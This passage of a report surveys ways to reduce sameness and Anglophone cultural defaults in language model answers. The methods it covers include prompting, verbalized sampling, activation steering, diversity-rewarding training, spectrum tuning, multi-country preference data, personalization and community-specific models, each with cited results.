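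All five increased variety on most embedding measures. With the poet prompt, the effective number of dimensions of the pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify, but it could not classify 39% to 45% of the answers, compared with 20% before. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

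Variety within each model grew more than differences between models, which did not grow reliably on one of three measures. A better prompt seems to make each model's output more varied without making the models clearly more different from each other. The remedy takes almost no effort, and a provider can add the wording itself, so users don't need to know about it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

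Verbalized sampling, proposed in the paper on typicality bias, asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program then picks one of the five at random, using the stated probabilities as weights. Without this method, each new conversation usually starts from the same place and ends with the same joke.

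The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks a model to state may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for many answers and measures how much of the range of possible answers each covers.

| Coverage on simple questions | 1 answer | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request for many answers | 6.1% | 48.2% | 89.8% |
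| GPT-4o, with probabilities | 6.1% | 46.6% | 84.3% |
| Llama 8B, plain request for many answers | 6.1% | 48.0% | 88.6% |
| Llama 8B, with probabilities | 6.1% | 48.0% | 89.8% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from writing the answers in one list, where each answer can depend on the ones already written. The drawback is extra text, most of which the user never needs.

Neither method makes the answers representative. A model could write five different condolences, all of them secular. It could also include a religious one but give it a probability of 5% in a country where 40% of people would choose it. The model generates these probabilities itself, and they don't have to match any population's preferences. Prompts that demand originality may even move answers further from what most people would say. Zhang, Milli and colleagues got wider coverage of values by asking for variety in values,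 a more specific request than asking for something unusual.

### Steering towards a country

Some methods change the model's internal state instead of the prompt. Khanuja and colleagues, who found the Anglophone default in free writing, also used their country profiles to counteract it. For Thailand, say, they subtract the average profile of the other 21 countries from the Thai one and convert the difference into a direction v in the model's internal state. While the model writes, they replace each state h with

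h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. No retraining is necessary.

They compared this with a prompt that began "I am from Thailand", or the relevant country. On Gemma 2 9B, two AI judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. Its cultural details were rarer in 53% of comparisons and more common in 17%. Combining steering with the prompt worked better still. The share of answers closest to the American or British profile fell from 60% with neither to 35% with the prompt and 24% in the most balanced steered condition.

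The comparison is somewhat biased towards steering because, for each country, the researchers chose the lowest strength at which steering scored higher than the prompt, then tested steering at that strength against the prompt. Results varied by country. Steering alone beat the prompt in 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. Combining steering with the prompt improved Egypt's result against the prompt alone to 13 wins and 5 losses.

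Amplifying a model's internal features requires access to its internals, which ordinary users of commercial assistants don't have. Amplifying them too strongly also ruins the text. When Nelson and Einhorn amplified the features related to cats in a Gemma model, they got recognisably cat-minded prose at a strength of 192 and nonsense at 300. They doubt that a social perspective is enough like "catness" for the method to carry over, since an abolitionist's outlook, for example, is a whole system of experience and judgement.

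A more serious objection is that a national profile can override what an individual user wants. Khanuja and colleagues built their profiles from about 200 statements per country, roughly half of them written by GPT-4.1. They warn that strong steering could produce caricatures. Their judges rewarded rare cultural details, but a Thai user may want an ordinary story about an office.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested whether models follow a local norm or allow a personal preference when the two conflict. In one situation, the Ethiopian norm is to eat from a shared dish, but someone would be more comfortable with a separate portion. Changing the country shifted models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and enforced the norm more often in Asian and Middle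 Eastern ones. Mistral 7B usually followed the norm even when both people involved preferred to ignore it.

Borah and colleagues also put the situations to people in five countries, who agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country. This may be because outsiders know a culture mainly through its rules, while insiders also know how often people break them. The models captured little of this disagreement, and their best correlation with human uncertainty was 0.24. Steering an assistant to be more "Ethiopian" could therefore serve some Ethiopians worse than the Anglophone default does.

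### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety during training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, present a method called DARLING. The model answers each request eight times, and a classifier groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

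quality score × diversity.

Suppose a user asks where to buy a wallet and a model generates eight answers. Six name Amazon and score 0.9 for quality, one names the specialist Bellroy and scores 0.8, and one is nonsense and scores 0.1. Each Amazon answer differs from only two of the other seven, so its reward drops to 0.9 × 2/7, or about 0.26. The Bellroy and nonsense answers differ from all the others, so their rewards stay at 0.8 and 0.1. Because quality is multiplied by difference, an answer must be both good and different to earn a high reward.

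Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests and compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only quality. The writing score is an Elo rating based on pairwise comparisons judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 5.28 | 636 |
| | quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
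| | DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none added | 2.95 | 737 |
| | quality only | 2.31 | 1,261 |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 1,531 |

Variety and quality both rose with training, so developers may have to sacrifice one for the other less often than they might expect. Before training, the larger model answered a real request about wallets with "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The user had asked for one suggestion without the reasoning, but the trained model gave its reasons every time.

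If two companies' models always answer "Amazon", their answers match every time, but if both spread their answers evenly over the same four shops, they match only 25% of the time. So DARLING could weaken a shared default even if every company used it. But a reward model still scores how good the answers are, and here AI models also judged the results. If the reward model gives religious condolences low scores, they stay rare even if they differ from the other answers.

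*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models on human variation. Its dataset covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including many people's survey answers and preferences. Each training example describes a task, then gives a series of answers in random order, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers. Its best prediction for the first answer is the whole population's distribution, but it has to adjust to the person for later ones.

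Standard instruction tuning damages this ability. It made predictions significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons with base models, and more accurate in 7. The clearest example is a test of predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, given up to 21 of the person's other answers. "Typical probability" here means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual answers.

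| Gemma 3 12B | Correct predictions | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.1% | 22% |
| Standard instruction tuning | 40.4% | 2% |
| Spectrum tuning | 42.6% | 26% |

The base, instruction-tuned and spectrum-tuned versions are right about equally often, but the instruction-tuned one is far too confident when it is wrong, which is a problem in a system that has to allow for disagreement. Across 15 such comparisons on held-out tasks, spectrum tuning gave better probabilities than the base model in 14, though its accuracy was significantly higher in only 3, about the same in 10 and lower in 2. The researchers applied it to base models of up to 14 billion parameters and replaced the usual chat format with one for predicting answers. A company would still have to combine it with the training that makes a model a useful assistant.

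Two newer methods let a user or developer turn on variety. *PRISM* (2026) gives models a controllable way to produce different kinds of answer, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special mode markers for the same purpose. A switch would suit people who want many answers to some questions, such as ideas for a party, and a single answer to others, such as the dosage of a medicine.

### Preference data from several countries

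A model can't learn a preference that never appears in its training data. If raters see four secular condolences, they can choose the kindest or the shortest, but they can't show that they wanted a religious one, so adding religious raters would change little.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this with requests from an earlier dataset about values. They tried to teach two Llama models each of four leanings (traditional, secular, survival and self-expression) using four methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Models trained on answers sampled in the ordinary way beat the originals barely more often than chance. Models trained on sets of four deliberately different answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the outcome, so the experiment shows that the models learned GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer, but not whether traditional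 people would prefer the result.

The researchers then used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five survey countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. An older dataset they list alongside it has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree instead of seeing only one person's choice.

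This is among the more expensive remedies, with pay of $28 to $90 an hour, and it covers no country in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. Developers also still have to decide how to use the better data. If they fit one reward model to all five countries, they face the 60/40 calculation again, with a larger and more varied majority.

### Fitting the answer to the person

Personalization avoids averaging across users by giving each one a separate reward. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism and describes reward models that adapt to a person or group from a few examples. In the condolence case, perfect personalization would send the religious reply to the 40% who want it and the secular reply to everyone else.

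A real system has to guess what each user wants. If it guesses right for a share g of users in each group, it serves a share g overall, so it beats the majority default only if g is above 60%. With a minority of 10%, g must be above 90%. Below these thresholds, personalization still helps the minority but serves fewer people overall. The poor record of simulated individuals suggests that guesses based on age, income or nationality will often not be accurate enough. Asking directly ("Would you like me to mention faith?") is slower but much more reliable.

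A common objection to personalization is that it isolates people. Users who always receive answers that suit their views encounter fewer other views, while a shared default at least gives people something in common. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and an assistant perfectly fitted to its user would reduce that exposure. This concern is reasonable for politics or religion but seems weaker for running shoes. It is also inferred from the effects of exposure, since no one cited here has measured isolation among assistant users. An assistant could personalize its recommendations and still present several views on contested questions. Privacy is a more immediate concern, because the system has to keep a record of what each user believes and likes.

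### Models built on one community's texts

A community could also have its own model. Nelson and Einhorn discuss two models limited to historical texts. Talkie-1930 was trained only on texts available up to 1930, and TypewriterLM only on texts up to 1913. Such a model has an older outlook by default, because its training data includes nothing later. In principle, the same approach could work for a living linguistic or religious community.

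Training a model only on texts from one period or community doesn't guarantee that it will reflect that group's perspective. In Nelson and Einhorn's preliminary trials, Talkie often sounded closer to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than to 1930. People within any period or community also disagree, and some publish much more than others. The answers of a model of 1913 are hard to check because nobody from that year can review them. This remedy is more promising for living communities, since they can review the answers of models meant to represent them.

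The main obstacle is that many communities have published far too little text to train a capable model of their own, since current assistants learn from trillions of tokens. Developers can instead adapt an existing model, but the adapted model keeps the original's defaults. This may be why models built for Indian users still gave answers closer to American opinion.

A compromise is to let a large general model consult several small community models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, Modular Pluralism, in which another model merges the different views into one answer. Merging could reintroduce the shared default if that model softens unusual views. The paper's own method trains one small model to write several perspectives directly. This is simpler to run, but the perspectives no longer come from separate bodies of text.

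### When users want the critics' choice

Some people are happy with the default. Someone new to Indian cinema may be glad that every assistant suggests *Pather Panchali*, and someone who asks for a private messaging app probably wants the one that specialists trust. Agreement among models can reflect good reasons, and a model that matched the public's tastes would often recommend whatever already sells best. Extra variety could also make an answer worse, for example by giving the second-best running shoe to a runner who has described their feet and budget.

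The request "Recommend a film" doesn't reveal which standard the user has in mind, and Jee and Shaw's results show that models can apply more than one. An assistant could recommend the critics' favourite, identify it as such, and add a popular alternative. This takes one more sentence and lets users who prefer popular films such as *Cars 2* see why the assistant didn't suggest one first.
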